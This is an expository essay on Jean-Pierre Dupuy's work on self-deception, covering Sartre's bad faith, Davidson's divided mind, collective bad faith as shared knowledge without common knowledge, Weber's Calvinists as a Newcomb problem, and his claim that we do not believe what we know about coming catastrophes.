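# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on self-deception and why we do not believe what we know

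## How can people hide from themselves something they know?

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher who divided his career between Paris and California. In 1982 he founded CREA, the philosophical research group of the École Polytechnique, and the University of Innsbruck's *Jean Pierre DUPUY* also lists a professorship at Stanford. He became known for the sentence "we do not believe what we know," which he has applied since 2002 to disasters that people see coming and fail to prevent.

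On most accounts of knowledge, nobody can know something without believing it, so a person who knows that a bridge is unsafe also believes that it is. In the 1990s Dupuy worked on a similar puzzle, self-deception, which means getting oneself to believe, or to go on believing, something that one has good reason to think false. Ordinary deception involves two people. A seller who passes off a plated trinket as gold knows that it is plated, and the buyer comes to believe that it is gold. In self-deception, one person must hold both the knowledge and the false belief. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Self-Deception* (2011), the American philosopher Alfred Mele spells out the consequence that self-deceivers must believe that something is false and, at the same time, believe that it is true.

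### Bad faith and the divided mind

Philosophers usually take the problem from Jean-Paul Sartre, although Hilpinen, in *Some Remarks on Self-Deception*, mentions a book about it from 1614. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Sartre called lying to oneself within a single consciousness "bad faith". One of his examples, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, is a woman out with a man whose romantic interest in her she has noticed. She has not decided what she wants. When he takes her hand, leaving it there would be flirting and pulling it away would spoil the hour, so she leaves it there without noticing that she has. She talks about Life while her hand lies in his like an object. She could hardly ignore his gesture so well if she did not know what it meant.

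An ordinary liar needs to know the truth fully and to have a victim who cannot see into his mind. A person in bad faith is both liar and victim, so he lacks this separation. In *Not to Know What One Knows* (1995), Dupuy recounts how Sartre rejected two ways of restoring it. The first spreads the deception over time, so that the person knows the truth now and has lost it later, but Sartre insisted that the knowing and the hiding belong to one project. The second appeals to Freud's unconscious, but the censor that keeps the truth down must both know and not know what it is keeping down, which is the same puzzle again.

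Sartre's own solution was to deny that belief is ever as firm as the puzzle requires. Someone who notices that he merely believes something has already begun to doubt it; in Sartre's words, "to know that one believes is no longer to believe". If all belief is this uncertain, a person can rely on a belief that he partly sees through, without needing a second person inside him to deceive him.

Donald Davidson, whose writings on self-deception Dupuy thought perhaps the most influential, argued that self-deceivers fully hold contradictory beliefs and that their minds are divided. In a 1986 essay, later collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he considers a man who is going bald. As Dupuy retells the case, the man uses cosmetic and, above all, psychological means to deny the obvious. He believes that he is bald, and because he dislikes the thought, he looks for evidence against it and comes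 to believe that he is not bald, while still believing that he is. Davidson accepts that the man holds both beliefs but rejects two other descriptions that seem to follow. The first is that the man believes the single proposition that he is both bald and not bald. Nobody can believe this, so an observer who attributes it to him has misunderstood him. The second is that the man does not believe he is bald. An observer who inferred this from the man's belief that he still has his hair would contradict himself, because he would be claiming that the man both does and does not believe the same thing.

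A boundary in the man's mind stops him from putting his two beliefs together. His desire to avoid the painful conclusion has put the belief that he is bald on the far side of it, along with the rule that one should judge by all of one's evidence. That desire causes his new belief without being a reason for it, just as Columbus's lust for fame was no evidence that he had been the first to sight land. Davidson made modest claims for the boundary. The two sides share most of their contents, neither acts as a separate agent, and he meant the picture only to make self-deception conceivable, not to explain its psychology.

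Sartre's objection to Freud applies to a censor that has to know things. Davidson also partitions the mind, but his boundary requires no such knowledge, because a desire produces it, much as fright produces a stammer. Dupuy is therefore too quick when he remarks in passing that Sartre had refuted Davidson in advance, on the grounds that a partitioned mind is Freud's idea again. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, report a different objection, that theories of this kind invoke divisions needed only to explain self-deception. They also point to "twisted" cases, such as the jealous husband who convinces himself of an affair that never took place. Davidson allowed that the self-deceived may come to believe what they fear, but a desire to escape a painful thought does not explain why they would.

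### The Stanford symposium and its volume

A symposium at Stanford in February 1993 brought together the French and American traditions of thought on self-deception. Dupuy edited the resulting volume, *Self-Deception and Paradoxes of Rationality* (1998). His introduction names three sources that nobody had brought together before: Davidson's philosophy of mind and action, the literature on the foundations of rational choice theory with its "paradoxes of rationality", and René Girard's theory of mimetic desire, according to which people learn what to want by imitating others. Dupuy hoped to connect Sartre's heirs with the analytic philosophers, but he thought both made self-deception "too intrapsychic", treating it as something that happens within one mind and neglecting the part that other people play in it.

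The book has eight chapters. Davidson opens it with "Who Is Fooled?", Ariela Lazar replies to him, and Mele contributes "Two Paradoxes of Self-Deception". Mark Anspach writes on madness, Sartre and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, and Lawrence Beyer on "Keeping Self-Deception in Perspective". The last three chapters, by Dupuy, John Ferejohn and Kent Bach, are part of the debate over rational choice. The social thesis was more the editor's project than something his contributors found, since no chapter title names Girard, and Davidson and Mele discuss self-deception within a single mind.

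Davidson's chapter starts with a newspaper column from that same February, in which William Safire wrote that Ronald Reagan had lied to himself about trading arms for hostages. Davidson argues that nobody can literally do this. A liar presents himself as believing what he asserts, and must keep his hearer from discerning that he does not. To lie to himself, he would have to act with an intention that he meant himself both to recognise and not to recognise. Davidson concludes that "lying to oneself" is a dead metaphor, and that Safire should have written that Reagan deceived himself, which people can do in less improbable ways. If Davidson is right, bad faith as Sartre defined it never happens.

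Mele goes further and gives up the comparison with deceiving others, which he says generates two paradoxes. The static paradox is that a self-deceiver seems to hold two contradictory beliefs at once. The dynamic paradox is about how anyone could get into that state, since a plan to fool oneself should fail once one knows of it, just as a trick fails on a victim who knows the trickster's plan. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, replies that ordinary cases involve neither contradictory beliefs nor a plan. On his account, a person deceives himself if his belief is false, the evidence he has favours the opposite, and he came to the belief because some motive biased the way he handled that evidence.

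His best support is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article warning that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease linked in its advanced stages to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the connection less convincing than women who consumed little, and much less convincing than the men did. Among the men, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the reported hazard was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The threatened women may have searched harder for flaws in the article, or read it with less care. Either would explain the result without assuming that they first believed the warning and then tried to disbelieve it.

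Critics of Mele object that what he calls self-deception is only wishful thinking. José Luis Bermúdez asks why, if intention makes no difference, a strong wish produces self-deception on some occasions but not on others. Mele answers that people demand less evidence for a hypothesis when wrongly rejecting it would be very bad for them. Parents who hope that their son is innocent of treason, for example, test the charge differently from the intelligence agents who work under him. Bermúdez remains unpersuaded. Mele's account also leaves out what makes Dupuy's sentence interesting, which is that people know the thing they do not believe. Mele avoids the paradoxes by not requiring that knowledge, and the women in Kunda's study may never have known that caffeine threatened them.

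Lazar shares Mele's suspicion of the divided mind. In her chapter on Davidson, *Division and Deception* (1998), she asks how someone competent to detect that a belief is irrational can still form it and keep it against strong or even conclusive evidence. Davidson's answer requires an intention to change one's mind and a mental partition to protect the result. In a 1999 article, Lazar rejected both the intention and the pair of contradictory beliefs. She argued that desire, emotion and fantasy directly shape what people believe. Baghramian and Nicholson describe the outcome as a hybrid that expresses a desire, as imagination does, and guides behaviour, as belief does. If she is right, the balding man has no strategy, and there are no contradictory beliefs for Davidson's partition to separate. Her view also explains why self-deceivers can seem half in a daydream, but it is less good at explaining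 why they avoid unwelcome evidence, such as their reflection in certain mirrors.

### Patients who know that they are ill

Dupuy had meanwhile published his own account in the 1995 article. There he adopts an American criticism of Sartre, that Sartre distinguished too sharply between lying to others and lying to oneself, when the interesting cases fall in between. Dupuy sees that if the distinction fails, other people become part of the structure of bad faith, and perhaps of consciousness.

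Dupuy first draws on Anspach, a young American anthropologist settled in France, whose symposium paper became *Madness and the Divided Self* (1998). Anspach imagines a liar who announces that he wants to deceive and that what he says is false. His listener faces a version of the liar's paradox, the ancient riddle of the man who says that he is lying. A person who lies to himself is always in that listener's position, because he has access to his own intention to deceive. Davidson had rejected the idea of literally lying to oneself for this reason. Anspach keeps the idea and takes the paradox to describe a condition in which some people actually live.

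The evidence comes from the patients of Étienne Esquirol, an early French psychiatrist, whose observations Anspach found in a 1980 book by Marcel Gauchet and Gladys Swain. Esquirol noted that a patient may know quite well that his mind is disordered, may try to believe his doctor, and still "lack the force of conviction". One told him, "I know all that, but my idea is there and I am not cured." Another said he would soon be cured if he could share Esquirol's belief that he was mad, but he could not. Anspach finds a loop in which the patient thinks he is mad because he does not believe he is mad, and thinks he does not believe it because he is mad.

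Dupuy contrasts Esquirol's patient with Davidson's balding man. The balding man has two contradictory beliefs, one of which causes the other. Esquirol's patient both has and lacks the same belief, and each condition causes the other. Anspach compares this to a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist on which a finger can move from one face to the other without crossing an edge. Belief and non-belief are on opposite sides of the strip, yet each leads into the other.

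Davidson ruled out describing someone as both believing a thing and not believing it, on the ground that whoever asserts this contradicts himself. Dupuy concedes that the combination is "strictly paradoxical" but denies that this makes it unthinkable. We can take the patient at his word without going as far as Dupuy. Hilpinen describes a person who believes something while believing that she does not believe it. She is wrong about her own mind, but neither she nor anyone describing her has to accept a contradiction, and Esquirol's second patient could well be like her. Esquirol's own phrase suggests, more simply, that the patient accepts the diagnosis as information but feels no conviction about it. This reading comes closest to "we do not believe what we know", though Dupuy does not make the connection in 1995. A couple of remarks by asylum patients, which reached Dupuy through three intermediaries,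 can establish that people sometimes describe themselves in this way, but not that sane people relate to ordinary facts in the same way.

### Secrets that everyone keeps

The article then turns to the theory of communication. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, developing an idea of Paul Grice's, held that a speaker who communicates intends both to inform the hearer of something and to inform the hearer of that intention. Dupuy borrows a counter-example from their book. Peggy wants John to mend her broken hair dryer, but she does not want to ask. She takes it apart and scatters the pieces around her as if she were repairing it, intending John to see that this is an act. John understands that she wants help and that she staged the scene to let him know. Both of her intentions have succeeded, but she has not asked him for anything.

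The arrangement suits them both. If John helps, he does so of his own accord and Peggy owes him nothing. If he doesn't, he has merely been inattentive, and she has avoided a refusal. Dupuy calls this a "negative collaboration" between two people who find it convenient to leave things somewhat unclear. He says it is not lying, because Peggy is hiding an intention to communicate, and that it is obviously not self-deception either.

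To describe the opacity exactly, he uses a distinction that game theorists and philosophers of language share. A group has shared knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With E(p) for "everyone knows that p", shared knowledge is E(p) alone, while common knowledge is the whole infinite series

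E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), …

In the case of the hair dryer, p is that Peggy wants help. Both she and John know this. Peggy knows that John knows, and John knows that Peggy knows her own wish. But John does not know that Peggy knows that he knows; he thinks she believes he missed the hint. The series breaks off at this third term, which is enough to give them both cover.

Dupuy finds the same pattern in a long dispute in French social science. Marcel Mauss observed in 1924 that people in many archaic societies exchange goods as gifts, which are voluntary in theory but obligatory in fact. He asked what force in the gift compels the recipient to give something back, and accepted his native informant's answer that the things themselves have a power. Claude Lévi-Strauss objected in 1950 that Mauss had let the informant mystify him. He argued that giving, receiving and returning are parts of a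 single system of exchange, whose reality lies in unconscious mental structures. Pierre Bourdieu replied in 1972 that gift exchange could not survive if the participants consciously saw it as the system Lévi-Strauss described. Someone who immediately hands back the same object has refused the gift. People must let time pass between the gift and the return so that each can appear to be an act of generosity.

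So the participants know the truth of reciprocity and hide it from themselves. Dupuy notices that the anthropologists have run into Sartre's problem and tried the two solutions Sartre had ruled out. Lévi-Strauss appeals to the unconscious, and Bourdieu spreads the practice over time. Unlike Sartre's deceiver, theirs is a collective, which has no consciousness in which to lie.

Dupuy takes his solution from an anecdote of Bourdieu's. In Kabylia, in Algeria, custom entitled workers to a meal at the end of a job. One worker announced that the meal could be converted into money and asked for the money. Bourdieu says that the worker betrayed "the best-kept and the worst-kept secret", the one that everybody keeps. Everyone already knew that the meal had a price, but once he said so aloud, they could no longer act as if the others might not know. Dupuy concludes that collective bad faith is shared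 knowledge without common knowledge, a situation that individuals protect because it is convenient for all of them. This is not paradoxical, and logic can describe it completely.

This may no longer count as self-deception, because no villager has to believe anything false about the meal. Each knows what it is worth and lacks only knowledge of what the others know. Dupuy had just denied that Peggy and John deceive themselves, and he gives the villagers' case the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) distinguishes two senses in which a group can be called self-deceived. In the first, its members have all acquired the same false belief through the same motives, which the villagers have not. In the second, the group as a body has committed itself to a falsehood despite the evidence it has, whatever its members privately think. The villagers might qualify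 in this second sense if their customs jointly commit them to treating the meal as a gift. Otherwise "hypocrisy", a word Dupuy also uses, fits better. Mele once complained that theorists who split the mind into little agents replace self-deception with the deception of one agent by another. Dupuy's solution invites a similar complaint, since it removes the paradox by dividing among several people what had been puzzling in one.

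Dupuy was aware that he had yet to explain the original case, an individual who lies to himself. At the end of his discussion of gifts, he asks whether such a person might always be engaged in a negative collaboration with someone else, so that the "self" in self-deception would be an alter ego within, but he says he cannot pursue the idea there. Later work on the social side of self-deception supports a weaker version, that other people help to keep such a belief alive. In one example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a woman with cancer and a devoted friend each overrate her chances, and each one's confidence strengthens the other's. But if the friend's support were the only cause of the woman's belief, she would be the victim of someone else's error, so her own motives must also contribute. How they do so is the old puzzle about a single mind. Dupuy leaves it open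 and spends the rest of the article on the Calvinists, who worked hard to acquire the signs of a salvation that, according to their own doctrine, God had already granted or refused.

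## Is it rational or self-deceiving to act as though one could choose the past?

Dupuy takes the example of the Calvinists from Max Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, in which Weber tried to explain why a doctrine that seemed to make effort pointless produced people who hardly ever stopped working. According to that doctrine, God has decided from all eternity who is elect and who is damned. Nobody knows which group he is in, and nobody can earn a place among the elect. Grace shows itself through signs, which believers acquire by acting, not by looking into themselves. The main sign is success in a profession, which takes methodical, unceasing work and leaves no room for enjoying the wealth that results. Dupuy sets aside whether Weber got his history right and examines only the logic of the choice.

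Weber thought predestination should logically have led to fatalism, since a believer whose fate God had already decided might as well take life easy. Most ordinary believers did the opposite. Popular Calvinism taught that they had an absolute duty to consider themselves chosen, because doubt was a sign of imperfect faith, and it recommended intense worldly activity as the way to become confident of their election.

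### A Newcomb problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle with the same structure. As Bertram (2012) describes it in *Max Weber's Newcomb problem*, a being that always guesses right offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only box A. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1,000,000 if the being guessed that you would take only A, and nothing if it guessed that you would take both. The contents are fixed before you choose. You can argue for taking both, because you will then get $1,000 more whatever A holds. But you can also argue for taking only A, because the people who do so find the million.

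In Weber's case, salvation corresponds to the million and an idle life to the extra thousand. Idleness is a dominant strategy because, whether people are saved or damned, they have a better time idling than working. Yet work is strong evidence of salvation.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two arguments are. Let salvation be worth 100 and an idle life 1.

| | Already saved | Already damned |
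|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 0 |
| Idleness | 101 | 1 |

Idleness is better by 1 in either column. Now suppose that the chance of being saved is 0.9 for a believer who works and 0.1 for one who idles. The expected values are

Work: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Idleness: 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 11

Work is worth much more than idleness, and it would still be worth more if the connection were very weak. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, work is worth 51 and idleness 50.

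This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which Kment defines in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* as ranking options by their evidential connections to possible outcomes. Causal decision theory ranks them by what the agent believes about their causal connections. Since work does not cause salvation, a causal theorist uses the same chance of salvation, p, for both options. Work is then worth 100p and idleness 100p + 1, so idleness is the better option whatever p is. Kment thinks that neither theory gets every case right. He takes Newcomb problems to support the causal theory and examples due to Arif Ahmed to support the evidential one.

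### The charge of self-deception

Dupuy uses the word "orthodox" for decision theorists who defend the dominant strategy of choosing both boxes. He finds their complaint about people who choose only one box much like one from an old religious quarrel. The Lutherans accused the Calvinists of believing in salvation by works, which outraged the Calvinists because it was the Catholic doctrine they most despised. The Lutherans thought that someone who made every sacrifice needed to obtain the signs of grace was acting as if the signs produced the grace, which they called magic.

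To turn this into a charge of self-deception, the orthodox theorist credits the Calvinists with two beliefs:

(1) By choosing to acquire the signs of grace, we have put ourselves among the elect.

(2) We have not put ourselves among the elect.

These contradict each other. The Calvinists want to believe that God chose them, so they hide (1) from themselves. If (1) also causes (2) without being a reason for it, they fit Davidson's model of the divided mind, and they are in the same position as his balding man. Dupuy admits that this is an acceptable interpretation. He proposes another, on which they hold two different beliefs:

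(3) We have not put ourselves among the elect, because God chose us.

(4) When we chose to work, we were free to choose the opposite.

Belief (3) repeats (2) and adds an honest reason for it, the doctrine itself. Belief (4) replaces (1). The Calvinists no longer contradict themselves, provided they can believe both that God's decree settles how they live and that their choice is free. They must therefore be compatibilists, who hold that determinism and free will can both be true.

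Dupuy explains this compatibilism with the example of Adam, which Sartre had used against Leibniz. When Adam took the apple, he could have left it, but he would then have been another Adam. For Leibniz, God chooses what Adam essentially is, and Adam's acts follow from that. For Sartre, Adam makes himself what he is by acting. Dupuy's Calvinist combines the two views. What he is determines what he does, but he still acts freely, and if he had chosen idleness he would have been a different Calvinist, one of the damned. Dupuy concludes that he literally has "the power to choose his predestination".

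That power cannot be causal, since a cause would then come after its effect. Dupuy takes it from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argued in "On Ockham's Way Out" (1986) that people can have counterfactual power over the past. If they acted otherwise, the past would have been different, although their act does not cause the past. Plantinga was answering an argument that God's foreknowledge rules out human freedom. Michon points out that such arguments start from the premise that no agent can modify the past. In one of Plantinga's examples, ants have moved into Paul's garden, and mowing the lawn this afternoon would destroy their colony, which God wants to preserve. God let them settle there because he foresaw that Paul would not mow. Paul is able to mow, but if he were going to, God would have kept the ants away.

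### Does the reply work?

It does answer the charge of contradiction. "Putting ourselves among the elect" can mean causing our election, or acting in a way that we would not have acted unless we were elect. The Calvinists can consistently deny that they do the first and affirm that they do the second. The orthodox theorist finds a contradiction between (1) and (2) only by using the phrase in the same sense in both.

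(3) and (4) do not settle whether the Calvinists are right to work. A believer could accept both, conclude that God chose him and that he is free, and still not work. To recommend work, Dupuy also needs to show that if the believer idled, he would have been damned all along, and that this is the kind of claim one should act on. In the 1995 article he draws this conclusion from what he calls a complex analysis, but he does not give the steps.

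Plantinga's example gives less support than it seems to for the view that it is rational to act as though one could choose the past. In his example, God foresees what Paul will do and arranges the ants accordingly. In the doctrine Weber describes, nothing people do can merit salvation, so God does not elect them because he foresees their hard work. Their work is an effect of his grace. "If he had idled, he would have been damned" therefore infers the absence of grace from the absence of work, much as we infer a coming storm from a falling barometer. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show that someone can secure grace by working, just as holding up the barometer's needle can't keep a storm away.

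On Kment's version of causal decision theory, we should compare options across possible situations that share every fact our decision does not causally affect, and God's decree is such a fact. A reader of Bertram's post imagined that your best friend may look into the boxes and then advise you, without telling you what is there. He will always advise you to take both. Likewise, an angel who had read the decree and cared only about the believer's welfare would always recommend idleness. An evidential theorist will answer that people who ignore the angel usually turn out to be saved. That is true, but on the causal view it is because God had already favoured them, and they would still have been saved if they had rested.

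Dupuy has a better defence in the determinism that he attributes to the Calvinists. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks whether someone who is confident of a deterministic theory, and cares only about speaking the truth, must say that the theory is true, and whether someone who faces Newcomb's problem must take both boxes. Causal theorists would like to answer yes to both, but determinism makes this awkward. If the past and the laws of nature together fix what a person does, then she could have acted otherwise only if the past or the laws had been different. A theorist who insists on keeping the past fixed while varying the act therefore has to say which law would have failed.

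Several philosophers defend taking one box without claiming any power over the past. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, does so within causal decision theory, using models that include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's states of mind must cohere over time, much as a golf swing needs its follow-through. These arguments are most persuasive when the being in the puzzle has read the chooser's character or intentions, because the same state of mind then explains both the guess and the choice. They are less persuasive in the Calvinist's case, because God issued his decree before the believer had any intentions and did not base it on them.

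Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, consider the possibility that declining the $1,000 causes the million to be in the box. Causal and evidential theorists would then agree on taking one box, and Price and Liu argue that this possibility is a real difficulty for the causal theory. Dupuy cannot use their argument as it stands, because he insists that the Calvinist's power is not causal. Another response is to deny that the believer has a decision to make. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, reports that Richard Jeffrey, long the leading defender of evidential theory, eventually took this view of Newcomb problems in general. Dupuy could not adopt it without giving up belief (4).

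On balance, the causal answer seems stronger for Weber's believers, because nothing about them affects the decree. But an irrational choice need not be self-deceived. A Calvinist could work for the sake of the sign, say so openly, and be mistaken about which decision theory to follow. Dupuy does not fully clear the Calvinists of self-deception. He says that their bad faith and their rationality "have the same structure", and that they illustrate the halfway position Sartre was looking for, since they think themselves neither wholly responsible for their election nor wholly uninvolved in it. If so, one cannot tell from the structure of the choice whether a given believer is rational or in bad faith. One would have to find out whether people who act for the sake of a sign admit it to themselves.

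### Cold water and healthy hearts

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested this on 38 undergraduates, who each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they had signed up for a study of the psychological and medical aspects of athletics. The Stanford University News Service described the procedure in its report on the 1993 symposium where Tversky spoke. The students first kept their arms in the water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them that there are two types of heart, one healthier than the other. They told one group that people with the healthier heart tolerate more cold after exercise, and told the other group that such people tolerate less. Then the students exercised and put their arms back in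 the water.

Most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had learned was healthy, and most denied consciously trying to change it. The few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. Tversky concluded that denying the attempt to oneself is "an essential step" towards inferring that one is healthier.

This seems to count against Dupuy's reading. His Calvinist can say, "I worked in order to have the sign, and I have it," and remain confident. Most of the students made no such admission, and those who did lost confidence. Still, a student who denies cheating may be saving face in front of the experimenter, and someone who has just pulled an arm out of icy water may not know how hard she tried. The comparison between those who admitted trying and those who denied it is also weak evidence, because the study had only 38 people in two groups and few of them admitted it.

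The two cases also differ in a way that favours the Calvinists. A student who forces herself to endure the water for longer spoils the test, which works only if tolerance reflects the heart and not the wish for a good result. She learns nothing about her heart from the extra seconds, so she has to overlook her effort if she wants the good news. For the Calvinist, effort is part of the sign. Weber reports that unwillingness to work was itself a symptom of lacking grace, so someone who drives himself to work has not faked anything by the standards of his own doctrine. He might have to hide from himself only that he works out of fear for his soul and not out of faith. The experiment shows that people chase signs they can fake, and suggests that they prefer not to notice, but it is weaker evidence about signs that consist of effort.

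Tversky also described self-deception in a way that requires neither Davidson's contradictory beliefs nor Dupuy's metaphysics. He compared the mind to a firm whose accounting department does not pass on all the essential information to production. On this view, a Calvinist might know why he works and know his doctrine about works, but never consider the two together.

Kent Bach, another speaker, thought the problem was a new version of the old mistake of confusing a sign of something with its cause. Researchers had just reported that balding men have more heart disease, perhaps because male hormones contribute to both. Bach predicted that some men who had never minded their baldness might now start treating it. The title of his chapter in the 1998 volume, "(Apparent) Paradoxes of Self-Deception and Decision", also suggests that he doubted the paradoxes were real.

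Dupuy, whose chapter in the volume is titled "Rationality and Self-Deception", told the same reporter that he disagreed with the concept of self-deception and saw instead "two irreducible forms of rationality". People use one when they act to bring about future benefits, as in giving up smoking, and the other when they act to have evidence of a salvation already settled. He assigned each its own conception of time, although the news report swaps the names "projected" and "occurring" relative to his later work. His rejection of self-deception goes further than the 1995 article, which accepts it as one possible reading of the Calvinists.

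### From predestination to promises

Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, extends the analysis to other behaviour that economists consider irrational: imitating others when uncertain, revising one's beliefs to relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting ones, the sunk cost fallacy, and weakness of will. In all of these, he argues, the agent credits herself with power over the past and observes herself as if from outside. He finds the same two features in people who follow the evidence in Newcomb problems, but he defends them as rational.

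The sunk cost fallacy is a clear example of acting as though one could choose the past. Someone who has spent a fortune on a failing business puts in more money, as if persisting could make the earlier spending wise. Weakness of will is a less obvious example. Perhaps a drinker who takes one more glass concludes from doing so that he was never the sort of person who could stop, as if he had no part in deciding the matter.

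The difficulty with these cases is that a defence of the Calvinists might also excuse the failing investor. The obvious way to separate them is by the evidence, since the Calvinist's doctrine links work to election, whereas the investor usually has no reason to think that persisting and having invested well go together. But Dupuy also lists a case where such evidence exists. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a hereditary factor might cause both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If he had been right, giving up would have been evidence of good genes but would not have protected anyone from cancer. Most people feel that a smoker who believed Fisher and enjoyed cigarettes might as well have carried on, and this intuition counts against the Calvinists too.

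The most ambitious extension concerns backward induction, which means working out what to do now by reasoning back from the last move. *Backward-Induction Arguments*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, gives the standard example of two players who play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. In each round, each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Ideally rational players would defect in the last round. Foreseeing this, they would defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Critics reply that the players might not expect defection if they had in fact been cooperating so far. The article tries to restore the argument by asking what the players would do and believe if the game had gone differently, and adds that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect people.

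Dupuy claims that this paradox is itself a Newcomb problem, and that reciprocal exchange can therefore be rational even when it depends on a promise that the other side has no reason to believe. The title of John Ferejohn's chapter in the 1998 volume, "Cooperation and Time", suggests the same subject. David Hume's story of two farmers can illustrate Dupuy's claim. Tom's corn is ripe today and Ruth's will be ripe tomorrow. Helping costs the helper 1 and brings the other farmer 3. If Ruth helps today and Tom helps tomorrow, each ends up with 2. But once Tom has his harvest in, he does better by staying at home, because he then keeps 3 and Ruth ends up with −1. Ruth foresees this and does not help, so both get nothing.

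Ruth is in the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. She helps only if she predicts that Tom will keep his word, so Tom gets 2 if he is someone who keeps promises and 0 if he predictably breaks them. Keeping the promise corresponds to taking one box. But the Calvinist does not know what God has decreed, so his work can still give him evidence of it, whereas Tom already knows that Ruth has helped him when his turn comes. Breaking his promise would give him no evidence that she had not, so he should now stay at home according to evidential as well as causal decision theory. To keep the promise on Dupuy's grounds, Tom has to accept that if he broke it, Ruth would not have helped him yesterday, even though he remembers that she did.

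## Why does Dupuy say that we do not believe what we know about coming catastrophes?

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), written just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dupuy discussed people who are bringing on disasters by their own conduct but live as though these disasters will never come. This is almost the reverse of the Calvinists, who acted as though a matter God had already settled depended on them. The book appeared in English in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. Childs notes in the review *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’* that one of its chapters is called "Knowing Is Not Believing".

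In a paper for a 2005 Stanford conference, Dupuy argued that the industrial way of life could hardly last another fifty years, because cheap fossil fuels were running out, the remaining reserves lay in politically volatile regions, and the climate was warming. He also cited the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity at most a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Dupuy expected nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom, to help with the energy problem but also to create new dangers.

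Dupuy wrote in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003) that even when people know a catastrophe is going to happen, they do not find it credible. *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* describes a prophet of doom whose information is sound but never enters his listeners' system of beliefs. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) make the strongest claim in *Living with Uncertainty*, where they hold that one can know a proposition without believing it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, normally rules this out.

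Dupuy's claim that we do not believe what we know can be read in two ways. He sometimes writes that people do not believe in the disaster although they have "every reason to know" that it will occur. Someone can have every reason to know a thing and still fail to draw the conclusion, in which case she doesn't know it yet, because knowledge is usually defined as requiring belief. Alternatively, "believe" may mean more than accepting a statement as true. A smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer without feeling that they apply to him. Dupuy usually seems to mean something like this. But if people count as believing a warning only when they act on it, then "they do not act because they do not believe" is true by definition and explains nothing, so he needs signs of disbelief other than the inaction itself.

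### Is uncertainty the obstacle?

Dupuy criticizes the precautionary principle. Under the version France adopted in the Barnier law of 1995, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, against a risk of serious and irreversible damage to the environment.

Dupuy thinks that the precautionary principle mistakes the kind of uncertainty we face. In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risk, where a probability can be calculated from observed frequencies, from uncertainty, where it cannot. In the 1950s Leonard Savage showed how to derive a subjective probability for any event from a person's own consistent choices. After that, economists had little reason to treat the two cases differently, and precaution became, in Dupuy's view, a glorified cost-benefit analysis. But the catastrophes he fears are single events,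 unlike throws of a die, and research may never make them predictable. An ecosystem can withstand damage for centuries and then collapse once it passes a threshold, so the warning comes too late. In technical systems, small early fluctuations can grow until they determine how the system develops. Nobody can usefully announce when a financial bubble will burst, because investors who believed the announcement would sell at once.

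He also objects that probabilities cannot capture moral luck, the way an unforeseeable outcome changes our judgement of an act. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, betting on black is right even if a white one comes out. But we judge a drunk driver who skids over a crossing differently if a child was on it. Dupuy compares humanity's choice of technologies to the driver's decision, because our descendants will judge that choice by its results.

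His main objection, however, is that uncertainty is at most an excuse for our failure to act, not the cause of it. Before anyone spoke of precaution, he says, governments waited for disasters to happen and only then acted. Scientists had made the dangers of global warming known more than a quarter of a century before Dupuy wrote. Their forecasts for the end of the century ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but half of that range came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that we fail to act because we do not know how we would react to the warning.

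The history of climate warnings shows that information was not enough, but it is weaker evidence that people did not believe what they knew. The other half of the spread in projected warming came from uncertainty about the climate itself, and a rise of two degrees calls for a very different response from a rise of six. Dupuy is also a little unfair to the precautionary principle, which is a rule of conduct and not a theory about why people delay. A rule against using uncertainty as an excuse is useful even when the excuse is insincere.

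Dupuy's objections are also in tension with each other. If the uncertainty is too deep for research to remove, how do we know that the catastrophes are coming? Perhaps we know that our way of life leads to some disaster, though not which one or when. But in 2003 Dupuy set out a forecast about fuel, geopolitics and climate, and wrote that nothing in it was uncertain. He claimed in it that new oil reserves were no longer turning up and that the techniques for exploiting old ones had reached their limits. Within a few years, American drillers were extracting huge quantities of oil and gas from shale. So readers who had doubted that part of the forecast were not refusing to believe something they knew.

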